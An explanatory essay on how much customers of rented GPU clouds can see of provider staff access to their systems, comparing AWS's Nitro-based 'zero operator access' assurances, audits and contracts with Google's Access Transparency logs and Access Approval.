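# What customers of rented GPU clouds can see of the provider's own activity

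## The layers of a rented GPU cluster and who records what happens in them

In cloud computing, customers rent computers over a network. The customer specifies the work, and the company that owns the machines runs it. Developers of the most advanced AI models depend on this arrangement. They have partnered with cloud companies to get the newest chips, the think tank Atlantic Council notes in *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026). Some of these companies are hyperscalers, the largest general clouds, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Others are GPU neoclouds, newer firms such as CoreWeave and Crusoe that mainly rent out clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use to train models.

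A tenant, meaning a customer whose work runs on a cloud company's machines, can log nearly everything its own people and programs do. The tenant's logs capture little of what the provider's staff and software do in the layers underneath, such as restarting servers, updating firmware, swapping disks and occasionally opening customer data. Security teams usually collect logs in one searchable system, called a SIEM (security information and event management), and look there for signs of an intruder. When an intrusion begins on the provider's side, most of those signs end up in the provider's SIEM. Whether any reach the tenant depends on the layer they come from and what the provider chooses to share.

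### The layers, from the building up

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, publishes a reference design for a training cluster called the DGX SuperPOD. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes the full version, which has 576 servers with eight GPUs each, or about 4,600 GPUs. Commercial clusters vary but have the same kinds of parts.

The lowest layer is the building, with its power, cooling, locked rooms and the technicians who replace failed hardware. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS) lists physical controls as something a customer "fully inherits", meaning that AWS does all of that work and the customer relies on it.

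Each server contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer used to manage the server. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes BMCs as operating separately from the operating system and allowing remote control even when the server is shut down. This helps technicians fix a failed server remotely, but it is a problem for anyone relying on security software inside the server. Neal Ziring of the US National Security Agency warned, in a release by the NSA (2023), that an intruder could use BMC firmware to control a server "while bypassing traditional security tools". CISA added a BMC flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

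NVIDIA's design puts the BMCs on an "out-of-band" network, which carries management traffic and is separate from the "in-band" network through which users log in. NVIDIA sees no need for users without special privileges to access the out-of-band network directly, and tenants of a rented cluster are usually such users. Keeping them off this network is good practice, but it also means they can't monitor it.

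Many clusters add a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. Providers often use DPUs to keep tenants apart, as CoreWeave does. NVIDIA says that the processor on its BlueField card controls the card's network functions by default, and the server only sends traffic through the card. An operator can also use NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost* tool to stop the server from managing the card at all. A tenant with full administrator rights on the server may therefore have none on the device that handles all its traffic.

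The host is the physical server together with the provider's software on it. Where several customers share a host, a hypervisor divides it into virtual machines and can start, stop and otherwise control each of them. AWS has published an unusually detailed account of this layer. In AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor waits for commands and never opens a connection itself. An attempt to open one would be a clear sign of a firmware flaw or an intrusion, and AWS has designed its service to contain the problem and send an alarm to its operators. AWS's management system also collects the command logs from each host at intervals. The account doesn't mention giving customers a copy of the alarms or the logs.

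The operating system that runs the customer's programs sits above the hypervisor, and the software that assigns work to machines sits above the operating system. This software may be a job scheduler such as Slurm or, increasingly, Kubernetes, an open-source system that spreads packaged programs (containers) over many servers. Kubernetes has its own control plane, which consists of a server that receives every command, a database of the cluster's state, and a scheduler. Whoever administers the control plane has authority over everything the cluster runs.

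Networks and storage run alongside these layers. One fast network links the GPUs, and a second often carries only storage traffic, which NVIDIA explains keeps the two from slowing each other down. Tenants read and write files by sending requests to a storage service. That service relies on a storage backend, the disks and software that hold the data. Crusoe, for example, runs its shared disks on a backend from VAST Data. An administrator can work directly on a backend without going through the service, so the service's request log may not record the access.

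The last layer, which spans all the others, consists of the tools the provider's own staff use to log in: gateways, support consoles, and accounts for automated maintenance. The UK government's *Summary of Cloud Security Principles* warns that if a provider administers its service insecurely, an attacker may be able to bypass security controls and steal or manipulate large volumes of data.

### Three ways to rent, and where the line falls

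Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under a shared responsibility model, in which the provider secures the layers it runs and the customer secures what it puts on top. Describing this division for virtual machines, an Amazon representative told GCN (2011), a magazine on government technology, "Everything from the hypervisor down is my problem." Other forms of rental divide the layers differently.

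Oracle's *Cloud Compute FAQ* describes a **virtual machine** as an isolated environment on a host that several tenants share. The tenant runs and patches its own operating system, and its logs begin at that layer. The provider runs the hypervisor and everything beneath it.

**Managed Kubernetes** gives the provider responsibility for more of the layers. According to Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model*, an undated page, Crusoe runs the control plane, the GPU network and the storage backend, and supplies the servers' operating system image. The customer decides when to apply updates and manages its own workloads and access rules. CoreWeave similarly manages everything "up to and including a healthy, validated Node" (one server in the cluster), according to a page last modified on December 3, 2026. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* for the clouds that use its designs leaves the tenant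 responsible for little more than its containers and how it connects them to the outside. These arrangements are convenient for tenants, but tenants no longer have sole control of two layers where they would otherwise keep their own records.

With **bare metal**, the tenant rents a whole physical server without a hypervisor, usually with full administrator rights. Oracle advertises that it installs "zero software" on such machines and that customers control everything from the operating system up. But Oracle still supplies the custom network card that isolates the tenant's network, and its hardware wipes and reinstalls the firmware whenever a server goes to a new customer. AWS also keeps some control of its bare-metal servers. Since there is no hypervisor to instruct, it controls the main board through a private connection to the BMC. Renting the whole machine therefore removes the provider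 from the operating system, but not from the hardware and firmware beneath it.

The categories also overlap. CoreWeave's managed Kubernetes runs on whole servers without a hypervisor, according to a CoreWeave page of July 10, 2026, but CoreWeave maintains the operating system image. A developer who reads "no hypervisor" on a sales page may therefore underestimate how much of the software is the provider's.

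The party responsible for a layer is also responsible for monitoring it. In *Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2020), the NSA says that providers are generally responsible for detecting threats to the underlying platform and that they monitor system logs for evidence of attacks on the hypervisor. Customers "usually cannot perform any security testing of the underlying cloud infrastructure", according to the agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), which advises them to consider assessments by outside evaluators instead. Under the shared responsibility models, a provider's duty to monitor a layer doesn't include showing customers the results. AWS refers customers to its compliance documents, and Crusoe offers them performance metrics and hardware telemetry, but neither company promises on its responsibility page to give customers a record of what its staff did.

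### Who holds the records

The table gives the usual arrangement. Individual providers depart from it, mostly in the rows on storage and staff tools.

| Layer | Events it produces | Who holds the records | Does the customer normally get them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | Door entries, camera footage, replacement of parts | Provider or its landlord | No |
| BMC | Logins, power cycles, remote-console sessions, firmware updates | Provider | No |
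| DPU | Changes to firmware and network rules, traffic counts | Provider | Rarely, and then mostly traffic data |
| Host and hypervisor | Commands to virtual machines, crashes, security alarms | Provider | No; bare metal has no hypervisor to log |
| Customer's operating system | Logins, running programs, file changes | Customer; under managed Kubernetes the provider may collect some too | Yes |
| Scheduler or Kubernetes | Commands, job placement, changes of permissions | Whoever runs the control plane | Often, at least for the customer's own commands |
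| Network | Connections, switch settings, faults | Provider for the switches, customer for its own traffic rules | In part: its own connections, seldom the switches |
| Storage service | Requests to read, write or delete; use of encryption keys | Provider | Often, if the customer turns logging on |
| Storage backend | Administrator sessions, internal copies, disk replacement | Provider | No |
| Staff login tools | Staff logins, reasons for access, approvals | Provider | Rarely |

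Where customers can often see a record, it is usually a control-plane audit log, which lists the commands sent to a cloud service's management interface. Even an accurate log may not be a complete history of the account. If an engineer at an AI developer deletes a storage volume, the log will show the engineer's name, the time and the command. If an employee of the cloud company instead copies the volume from the backend, the log may have no entry for the copy, because the employee sent no command through the customer's interface.

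A record of the employee's visit would belong in a staff-access log, which shows the customer when provider employees reached its data or machines. Google is one of the few companies to offer both this and a log of activity by the customer's own users. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* distinguishes Cloud Audit Logs, which record what members of the customer's organization did, from Access Transparency logs, which record what Google's personnel did when accessing customer data. Each Access Transparency entry includes the time, the action and the reason for it, such as a support case number. The idea is old, and the UK government's cloud principles already asked providers to give customers the audit records they need to monitor access to their data, since otherwise customers could not detect malicious use in reasonable time. Most providers supply only the records of what the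 customer's own users did.

### How a compromise can begin on the provider's side

Provider-side compromise means misuse or intrusion that begins in systems or staff accounts run by the cloud company. It excludes breaches caused by customer mistakes, such as leaving a storage bucket open to the public or losing a password. Those are far more common, and in its 2020 paper the NSA ranks customers' configuration mistakes as the most common weakness in the cloud. The paper's list of threats also gives three sources of provider-side compromise.

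One risk is a dishonest or coerced employee. The NSA describes malicious administrators who use their privileges to read, change or destroy customers' stored data. *Picking AI's brain*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists bribery and extortion among the ways to steal AI models. In the provider's records, such a person looks like an authorized employee doing authorized things, and anything unusual would appear only in the timing or the stated reason. According to its December 2026 page, CoreWeave limits its employees' access to customer data to "critical operations", but a customer can judge whether an operation was critical only if it learns that the operation took place.

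An outsider may also use a provider employee's stolen or borrowed account. The NSA expects criminals and groups working for governments to do this. The log entries carry the real employee's name, so any staff-access log the customer gets shows apparently legitimate access.

The remaining source is another tenant who has broken out of its own virtual machine or container into the provider's systems. In January 2020 the NSA rated this as rare and very difficult to do. It knew of no reported case at a major cloud, though two teams had escaped from a hypervisor at a hacking competition in 2017. For especially sensitive work it recommended bare metal, because no other tenant shares the server, but this doesn't protect against the provider's employees. Evidence of a breakout would appear first in the host and hypervisor logs, and there might not be an employee's name in any record.

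One company usually runs all of a provider's layers, so they offer less of a check on one another than they would if different companies ran them. *C8s* (2026), a design for running Kubernetes in encrypted memory, treats the cloud company as trustworthy as keeper of the hardware but untrustworthy as operator of the hypervisor. The paper acknowledges that the same company usually does both.

### What a training run has to lose

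The most valuable thing in the cluster is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief would get the model without making that investment, and could also remove its safeguards and redistribute it, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The thief would also be free of the legal and commercial pressures that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, now push developers to deploy their models safely.

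Copying a model's weights leaves the tenant with nothing missing, but the transfer may reveal the theft. Weights run to terabytes, which IAPS considers an advantage for defenders because files that large are hard to move unnoticed. IAPS also points out that the weights can leave through either the main or the management network. A tenant may have records of its own connections on the main network, but only the provider can notice a transfer on the management network.

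*AIBoMGen* (2026), which proposes a system for documenting what went into a training run, lists tampering with datasets and with the files that define the model as threats that can disrupt the result. A developer that keeps cryptographic fingerprints of its files can detect that a file has changed, but the fingerprints don't show who changed it or from which layer.

Checkpoints are saved copies of a model's weights and training state from which a run can resume after a fault. Losing them can mean repeating weeks of computing, and CoreWeave leaves backups and recovery to the customer. A developer will notice a deleted checkpoint when the next attempt to load it fails, but it is hard to tell sabotage from an accident. Servers in large clusters break often enough that CoreWeave advises customers to save checkpoints regularly and expect to lose nodes, so a developer with no record of the provider's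 actions will probably blame a missing file on another fault.

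## The case for assurance instead of logs

A staff-access log is useful only if the provider's staff can reach something worth logging. AWS bases much of its security argument on preventing such access. An undated AWS page about operator access describes several core services as having "zero operator access", meaning its employees have no technical way to get at customer data in them. If nobody at AWS can read the memory of a training server, a log of who read it would always be empty, and the customer would do better to ask for evidence that the restriction works. Security engineers call this evidence assurance, and it can come from design documents, outside reviews, audits or contracts.

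Prevention suits AI developers particularly well because, although a log might show that someone had copied a model's weights, the thief would already have them.

AWS also argues that it watches its own staff closely. It traces every operator action to a real person and allows no shared accounts. Software on its machines sends events to a central store that AWS's security team runs, and an alarm goes off if that software stops working. Managers and a separate security organization receive regular summaries of what operators did. A customer would struggle to do this monitoring from outside. It doesn't know which repairs AWS scheduled for the night or what a normal week of maintenance looks like across a data center, so it often couldn't tell a suspicious log entry from a routine one.

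### How the Nitro System keeps staff out

The barrier on AWS's servers is the Nitro System, a combination of custom hardware and software that AWS launched in 2017. It underlies all modern machines in Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), AWS's service for renting servers. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, the AWS engineer Liguori contrasts Nitro with typical commercial hypervisors, which give administrators full access to the system.

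Nitro moves most of the provider's work off the server's main processor. Separate cards with their own processors handle networking, storage and management. A security chip protects the server's firmware against unauthorized changes. Only a small hypervisor remains on the main processor, with no login, no command line and no networking software of its own.

AWS employees who do maintenance have to use a fixed set of administrative commands. To restart a server, for example, an employee sends a request with a short-lived digital token tied to their identity and permissions. AWS's control plane sends the command to the Nitro Controller, the component that manages the server. The controller checks the command and passes it to the hypervisor over a private connection inside the machine. The hypervisor carries it out and returns a result. AWS writes in its paper on Nitro's design that none of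 these commands can access customer data on the server, and that even its most privileged operators have no other way into the server.

*API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), a review by the security company NCC Group, describes further limits on employees. Quotas cap how many machines an employee's commands can affect in a given period. Employees can't run their own code on a host, move a customer's data to another machine, or give one customer's server a special version of the software. The design also leaves out emergency access, which staff would usually use to bypass normal controls in a crisis.

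The claim is more credible because these limits make AWS's own work harder. When a fault is too subtle to diagnose with the permitted commands, AWS's engineers can't log in to investigate, so they have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate test hardware.

Redford and Kuan compare the worst that a malicious operator could do through Nitro to a small hardware failure, which most customers can tolerate. A developer in the middle of a training run has more to lose, because stopped servers waste computing time, and the developer expects some servers to fail anyway. Nitro therefore protects the secrecy of the weights much better than it protects the training schedule.

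### Where the records go and what reaches the customer

AWS logs every administrative command to a Nitro host, including the ones it refuses. According to Redford and Kuan, the entries go to a dedicated log stream in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. AWS constantly monitors the stream for unusual requests, and the reviewers report that this works well in internal exercises with simulated attackers.

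The Nitro development team created and manages the stream, so the engineers who build the barrier also maintain the record of its use. AWS says more generally that different teams run its access controls and its access monitoring. Neither the review nor AWS's own account of Nitro mentions a copy of the stream for customers.

Customers rely instead on CloudTrail, AWS's control-plane audit log, where a few kinds of entry record what AWS did.

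**Support staff reading metadata.** AWS installs a support role, a set of permissions for its support tools, in every customer's account. According to AWS, the role can read metadata about the customer's resources but not customer data. Every call it makes appears in CloudTrail. AWS's *How do I use Athena to query my CloudTrail logs* contains instructions for finding these calls.

Metadata can still be sensitive. It includes the names of resources and the permissions on them, which would help an intruder work out where a developer keeps its checkpoints and who can read them. In its Service Terms of May 11, AWS (2026) excludes such information from what it calls the customer's content.

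According to the role's documentation, customers can't delete it themselves, and only those with an Enterprise Support plan and AWS's system for managing groups of accounts can ask AWS to do so. AWS's operator-access page, however, states that each customer can disable the support roles. AWS also adds permissions to the role every month as it launches new services and features.

One AWS service often needs another to finish a job for the customer. For example, a storage service may need the customer's encryption key to open a file. AWS requires cryptographic proof that the customer authorized the operation before the key can be used, and CloudTrail records the action. AWS says it has no master key that would let one service access a customer's resources in another without the customer's authorization. CloudTrail gives customers a good record of automated activity that follows from their own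 requests, but like other control-plane logs, it can miss an engineer's work on the storage backend.

AWS Support authorization, a newer feature, comes closer to a staff-access log. It covers support staff who need information that "might contain your data" (AWS 2026, technical reference last published July 17).

The feature is a form of access approval. Support staff send a request, and the customer either rejects it or creates a permit. The permit lists the actions that staff may take and the resources they may see, and can set a time window. AWS signs it with a key that the customer controls. AWS says its support staff can't reach the information without a permit. The permit stops working when the support case closes.

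CloudTrail then records the request, the use of the permit and each action that follows. If support staff read the same diagnostic data three times, the customer gets three entries. AWS's sample entries include the time, case number, resource and action, but not the employee who took it. Customers can set up alarms for these events, so a security team could learn of access soon after it happens.

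The value of the approval depends on how the customer uses it. A customer can approve access in advance, even for every action on every resource in a region. This saves time when something breaks, but it means the customer doesn't review each request before it goes through.

Which services the feature covers may matter more. The examples in AWS's *Discovering support actions* all come from RDS, its relational database service, and involve things like diagnostic data and database query logs. A developer can query AWS's system to see which actions exist for any other service, and should do so before relying on the feature for its training cluster.

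Support authorization also changes the argument about empty logs, because there is now some access to report. With the customer's consent, AWS support staff can get information that may include customer data, although AWS writes on its operator-access page that they don't have access to that data.

### Which parts of a training cluster AWS's claim covers

AWS names five services with zero operator access: EC2, its key management service (KMS), its managed Kubernetes service (EKS), its Lambda service for running small programs, and the messaging app Wickr. It introduces the list with "including", so other services may qualify.

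EC2 is the most important of the five for a developer, because AWS uses it to rent out both its NVIDIA GPU machines and those with Trainium, its own AI chip. AWS says Nitro's protection is inherent to any EC2 machine built on Nitro. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, the AWS engineer Wilson (2026) says the design also enforces confidentiality across "AI accelerators", but this is one line on a conference slide, and he doesn't explain there how the protection works inside an accelerator.

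| Part of the cluster | What AWS claims |
|---|---|
| GPU and Trainium machines (EC2) | Staff can't log in to the host or read the machine's memory |
| Disks attached to those machines | Staff can't read encrypted disks; customers can leave some network-attached disks unencrypted |
| Managed Kubernetes (EKS) | Zero operator access |
| Encryption keys (KMS) | Zero operator access |
| S3, AWS's main service for storing files | Not among the five; customers can encrypt files with keys that AWS can't use without their authorization |
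| FSx for Lustre, a fast shared file system | Not among the five |

The storage rows matter because every checkpoint saves a copy of the model's weights to storage. During training, the weights are in the memory of EC2 machines, where AWS's claim of zero operator access is strongest. If the checkpoints go to S3 or FSx for Lustre, that claim no longer clearly applies, and the developer depends more on encryption and on AWS's rules for its staff.

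Those rules allow some access. AWS writes that its staff may need to reach internal systems that "may store or process customer data", for example to fix a service, and that it then applies an additional layer of controls. On its privacy page, AWS prohibits remote staff access to customer data but makes exceptions. A rule with exceptions is weaker protection than a server without a login, and a staff-access log could report each time staff use an exception. AWS says it logs, monitors and audits any access to these internal systems, but on its operator-access page it doesn't promise to show customers those records.

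### What NCC Group reviewed

AWS hired an outside firm, NCC Group, to review Nitro in late 2022, and NCC Group published the results on May 3, 2023, in Redford (2023), *Public Report*. The reviewers considered seven claims. Most are that AWS employees can't log in to a host, use an administrative command to reach customer content on it, or get at data on encrypted disks or in encrypted network traffic. The others are that administrative commands always require authorization, that AWS always logs them, and that hosts run only tested and signed software from an approved deployment service.

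Redford and Kuan found no gaps in Nitro's design that would undermine any of the seven claims, and concluded that the design fully supports them. Over several weeks of discussions and analysis, they interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and used an AWS system to read internal documents, without taking copies.

But the reviewers did no testing or other hands-on work with a server, and they didn't closely examine how AWS built individual components. The review excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro cards and their firmware, the wider EC2 control plane and physical security. The reviewers also say they can't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them, or for whether the system AWS built matches the design.

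The review is best read as a competent second opinion on the system's design. Liguori goes further, writing that it "validates" the seven statements about AWS's production hosts. But the review did not cover firmware, and a firmware flaw could let someone into a system designed without a login.

The reviewers' argument about motives is also weak for this purpose. They say that AWS's employees have no reason to want access to customer data and that such access would run against AWS's business goals. That may be true of most employees and most data, but a frontier model's weights are valuable enough for an outsider to bribe or threaten an employee, and AWS's incentives as a company offer little protection against that.

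### What the machine-checked proof covers

AWS has since produced much stronger evidence for one of the parts that NCC Group left out. Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* (December 2025) announced a small program that sits beneath the Nitro hypervisor and controls which parts of the server's memory each virtual machine can reach. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through this program and can't read a customer's memory directly. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, AWS has made it available on all machines with its Graviton5 processor.

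AWS's engineers proved mathematically that the engine keeps virtual machines apart, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. The models and proofs ran to about 260,000 lines at the announcement and about 330,000 when Chong, Dockins and colleagues presented the work at a 2026 conference on theorem proving.

The central confidentiality result compares two servers in identical states, except that one virtual machine holds different private data on each. When both servers run the same operations, an observer outside that virtual machine must see the same thing on both, apart from anything the virtual machine is allowed to release. If this always holds, the observer can't learn the private data by watching or by issuing commands.

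Chong and colleagues also proved that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of another unchanged, and that the engine does what its specification requires without crashing or misusing memory. The proof covers every possible case for the operations it includes, whereas a test can only try some of them.

Those are the core operations for creating, running and shutting down virtual machines. Chong and colleagues had not yet covered the management of PCI devices, which usually include a server's GPUs, or the handling of signals that devices send to a virtual machine. Saidi says AWS will extend the proofs to all the major components that affect security.

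The engine runs on machines with Graviton5, a general-purpose processor rather than an AI chip, and Saidi doesn't mention GPU or Trainium machines. AI developers therefore can't assume that the proof applies to their training servers unless AWS confirms it for the exact machine type.

The proof also depends on assumptions, including that the hardware works correctly and that the compiler translates the engine's code faithfully. *What the Proofs Assume*, from the developers of seL4, an earlier verified operating-system core, similarly warns that even mathematical proof offers no absolute guarantees about the physical world. The proof does not cover a technician who tampers with a server or anyone who works on the storage backend.

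AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's code and proofs. That would partly fix the problem with the NCC Group review, because outsiders could check the work itself instead of relying on interviews. A customer would still need evidence that its own server was running the verified code. EC2 instance attestation, which AWS introduced in 2025, provides related evidence about the software on the customer's machine.

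### Contracts, audits and breach notices

Few providers can offer anything like Nitro. The more common forms of assurance are a promise in a contract and a report from an auditor.

AWS also uses contracts. It says its Service Terms include the controls that keep operators out of Nitro, which makes those controls a legal commitment. This gives AWS a strong reason to keep its word, but a developer can enforce the promise only if it learns that AWS broke it, and most of the evidence would be in AWS's own logs. For security in general, the standard AWS customer agreement promises only "reasonable and appropriate measures".

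SOC 2 reports are the usual form of audit. An independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

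Suppose a provider requires a manager's approval before anyone logs in to a production system. The auditor might select some logins from the audit period and check that each had an approval. The customer learns whether the sampled logins were approved, but it doesn't get a list of them and usually can't tell whether any involved its own machines.

An audit report may not mention an intrusion until long after it happens. In a management statement based on the same criteria, AWS (2024) confirmed that its controls were effective from October 1, 2023 to September 30, 2024, and provided "reasonable assurance" that it met its commitments. An intrusion in October 2024 would fall just after that period. If the next report covered the following twelve months, a customer would wait about a year for any mention of it.

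A customer can still learn things from an audit that it can't learn any other way, such as whether the provider removes access from people who leave and whether anyone reviews the alerts. A developer should be wary of a provider that can't show these basics. But the audit report describes how well a set of controls usually works, not whether anyone accessed a particular checkpoint.

Breach notices are supposed to answer that question. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a company that processes personal data for another to report a breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it. A provider that takes eight months to notice an intrusion can therefore still comply by reporting it in the ninth month.

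AWS's Service Terms incorporate a data processing addendum for customers who use AWS to process customer data, as the addendum defines it. The AWS clause reproduced in Law Insider's *AWS Assistance Sample Clauses* requires AWS to include in its notice the information about the incident that it "is able to disclose", taking into account any restrictions on disclosure. So the developer might learn that a breach happened without getting the log entries it needs to work out what the intruder took.

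AWS's privacy page uses "customer data" to mean the personal data that a customer uploads. If the same meaning applies to the breach notice, a theft of model weights might not trigger it, because weights aren't obviously anyone's personal data. A developer renting a large cluster can negotiate its own contract, and it would be sensible to name weights, checkpoints and training code in the notice clause.

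**Inspection rights** go further. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. When such a firm relies on a technology provider for a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, its regulator and any auditor it appoints unrestricted rights to enter, inspect and audit, as well as the right to copy relevant documents on site. If an inspection would affect the rights of the provider's other customers, as could easily happen in a shared cloud, the parties can agree on a different form of assurance.

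DORA shows that lawmakers can require a cloud company to let customers inspect it, but it doesn't help most AI developers, because they aren't financial firms. Under AWS's default terms, customers who use EC2 waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers. Even a developer that negotiated inspection rights would only be able to visit occasionally. An inspector could read the provider's staff-access records, which is an improvement on a SOC 2 report, but probably months after the events.

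### Who checks the provider's monitoring

Customers still cannot check the monitoring themselves. AWS writes that its checks and balances ensure that "no security event could go undetected", a very strong claim that customers cannot verify with anything AWS gives them. NCC Group learned about Nitro's monitoring from the people who run it, and auditors see only samples from the past. If AWS's analysts wrongly dismiss an alert, customers hear nothing, so they cannot distinguish a missed incident from the absence of one.

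A defender of AWS could fairly reply that staff-access logs have the same weakness. The provider writes those logs too, and the customer can't prove that they are complete. A developer that doesn't trust AWS to monitor its employees has little reason to trust the logs either.

I think this reply works against anyone who treats a staff-access log as proof, but it leaves out a more ordinary benefit of the log, which is that a second party reads it. AWS's analysts know what normal maintenance looks like, while the developer knows whether it opened a support case and whether its storage was broken on the night someone came to repair it. An intruder using a stolen employee account might give a reason that looks fine to AWS but obviously wrong to the developer. Support authorization already uses this knowledge, since the customer sees the case number and can refuse the request.

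The same benefit would be smaller on Nitro hosts. If the administrative commands really can't read memory, a log of them wouldn't show that weights had been stolen, although it could help a developer learn why its servers kept restarting. The benefit would be larger for shared storage and AWS's internal tools, where AWS allows for some staff access and doesn't share the records.

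## The case for showing customers staff access at Google, Microsoft and Oracle

Google, Microsoft and Oracle also restrict what their staff can reach, but they assume that some access to customer data is unavoidable. In a white paper, Google Cloud (2020) wrote that "One hundred percent perfect security does not exist." Its staff may need to look at customer data when customers lose access to their own files and ask for help, when engineers have to recover data after a service fails, or when courts demand records. They may also need to look when Google investigates fraud and abuse, for instance after its detectors find malware mining bitcoin on a customer's virtual machine.

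The argument is that if a provider's staff will sometimes access customers' systems or data, customers should see each instance and, where possible, approve it first. Google's terms of service promise that it accesses data only when necessary to provide the service. When Google released its staff-access logs in 2018, product manager Joseph Valente presented them as a way to check that promise, according to eWeek's *New ‘Transparency’ Logs Tell Customers When Google Accesses Cloud Data*. Oracle similarly argues that without a system like its own, customers couldn't independently check how the provider handles staff access.

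Requiring approval also lets the customer refuse access before it happens, which addresses the objection that a log entry arrives too late to stop a theft.

### What a Google log entry contains

Google turns on Access Transparency, its log of staff access, by default for every organization that uses Google Cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* as of December 2026. Customers can send the entries to their SIEM and set an alarm for events such as an unusual number of accesses in a day.

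Google publishes a sample entry, in which an engineer reads something in the customer's file storage while working on a support case.

| Field | In the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The file "foo123" in a Cloud Storage bucket | What the employee accessed |
| Action | GoogleInternal.Read | A read through an internal Google interface, with no changes |
| Time | 16:06:24 UTC, December 18, 2017 | When Google wrote the entry |
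| Reason | Customer-initiated support, case "bar123" | One of five reason codes, plus details |
| Location | Desk in the US, access from Canada | Where the employee normally works, and where they were |
| Employer | Google LLC | The company that employs them |
| Job category | Engineering | Their type of job, but not their name |
| Permission | Reading log data; reading settings | The most the employee's access allowed |
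| Approval | Link to a request | Present only if the customer uses Access Approval |

The location, employer and job category of the staff member, which Google added in November 2022 according to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency release notes*, can help customers spot a stolen account. If an engineer connects from an unexpected country, the customer has reason to ask Google about it. This clue is missing when the job category is "Support Agent", which means an AI agent did the work, because Google then gives no location.

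Customers can check the stated reason for staff access most easily when it is a support case. The other four reason codes cover troubleshooting that Google started itself, responses to outages, legal requests, and reviews for security or abuse. Google Cloud doesn't share the internal ticket number for its own troubleshooting, so the customer has nothing to compare the entry with. Those entries should at least stand out, because Google Cloud wrote in 2020 that staff access resulted overwhelmingly from customers contacting support or otherwise starting the process.

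The entries are less precise about what the employee saw. A permission to read data means the employee could have reached customer data, but Google Cloud warns that it doesn't confirm they did. Even the "read" action can refer to reading a file's access settings instead of the file. None of the documented fields gives the amount of data, which matters to a developer worried about model weights because copying several terabytes is very different from checking whether a file is corrupt.

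Entries seem to arrive quickly. The two timestamps in the sample are about 13 seconds apart, and Google called the logs near real-time in a 2020 paper, but the guide to the logs includes no guaranteed maximum delay.

### Which parts of a cluster Google covers

Google Cloud's *Supported services*, as of September 2026, includes nearly everything a developer needs for training:

- Compute Engine, the service through which Google rents out virtual machines, including those with GPUs
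- Cloud TPU, which offers Google's own AI chips
- Google Kubernetes Engine
- Cloud Storage and Persistent Disk
- Managed Lustre, a fast shared file system

Google added general support for Cloud TPU in September 2025 and for Managed Lustre in February 2026. The storage coverage is especially valuable because AWS's claim of zero operator access is weakest for storage.

Developers who use Google's managed AI platform, formerly called Vertex AI, can see less of what Google's staff do. Google says it doesn't always log staff access to data there.

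The log gains an entry only when staff access content that the customer uploaded. A technician who updates a server's firmware without touching that content probably wouldn't appear in it, although a firmware change can matter a great deal to the customer's security.

### What Google leaves out

The most important of the five exceptions in Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* is for Google's standard automated systems. Software constantly copies, moves and checks customers' files, and a log of all that would be too long for anyone to read. Instead, before a job can access data this way, Google checks that several people have reviewed the job's code for security and privacy.

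In its 2020 paper, Google Cloud describes three kinds of log: the customer's own activity, staff access, and "deployment integrity", or whether unreviewed code has run in sensitive systems. Customers can see the first two but not the third. If a malicious change got into Google's automated systems, Google's security team might receive an alert, but the customer's staff-access log could stay empty.

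Google also leaves an access out of the log when the law forbids telling the customer. Its policy is to send governments to the customer first, and it has a reason code for legal requests that it can disclose. Because of this exception, an empty log can't prove that nobody at Google opened the data, although access under a lawful order isn't a security compromise.

The remaining exceptions are narrower:

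- **Access the customer granted.** If a developer gives a Google employee a role in its own project, that person's actions go into Cloud Audit Logs, and only if the customer has turned on the relevant logging.
- **Access that doesn't target customer data.** Google's example is an employee who looks up the average size of records in a database that holds many customers' content.
- **Names.** Staff can see the names of projects, storage buckets, virtual machines and Kubernetes clusters without creating an entry. Like the metadata that AWS's support staff can read, these names could guide an intruder.

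### Approving access at Google

Customers who want to approve staff access in advance can turn on Access Approval. Google's staff must then request access and wait for the customer's approval, which the customer can revoke at any time, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*. Google Cloud's *Supported services* list for Access Approval shows that the feature covers the same parts of a training cluster as the log.

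An approval can be broader than it looks. The sample request in Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request* is for access to an entire project for five days. Approving access to a resource also grants access to everything inside it, so a customer who lets Google staff inspect a bucket also lets them read every file there. A developer could keep its checkpoints in a separate project, so that it can let Google fix problems elsewhere without exposing the model weights.

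Google's system may also approve access automatically, without waiting for the customer, during an urgent outage or for a legal request. The request then appears in the customer's history as "auto-approved", and the access still produces the usual log entries. Google used to leave such accesses out of the approval history. It now disables automatic approval for customers of two products with stricter controls, EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications and Sovereign Controls by Partners. Other customers can require their own encryption key to sign each approval and combine this with Key Access Justifications.

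Google Cloud warns that Access Approval may greatly slow its support, and that its service guarantees don't cover disruption the feature causes. It advises customers not to use Access Approval on projects that need high availability and a fast response, as most large training runs do. A developer may reasonably require approval for access to the storage that holds its weights, but not to the machines that do the training.

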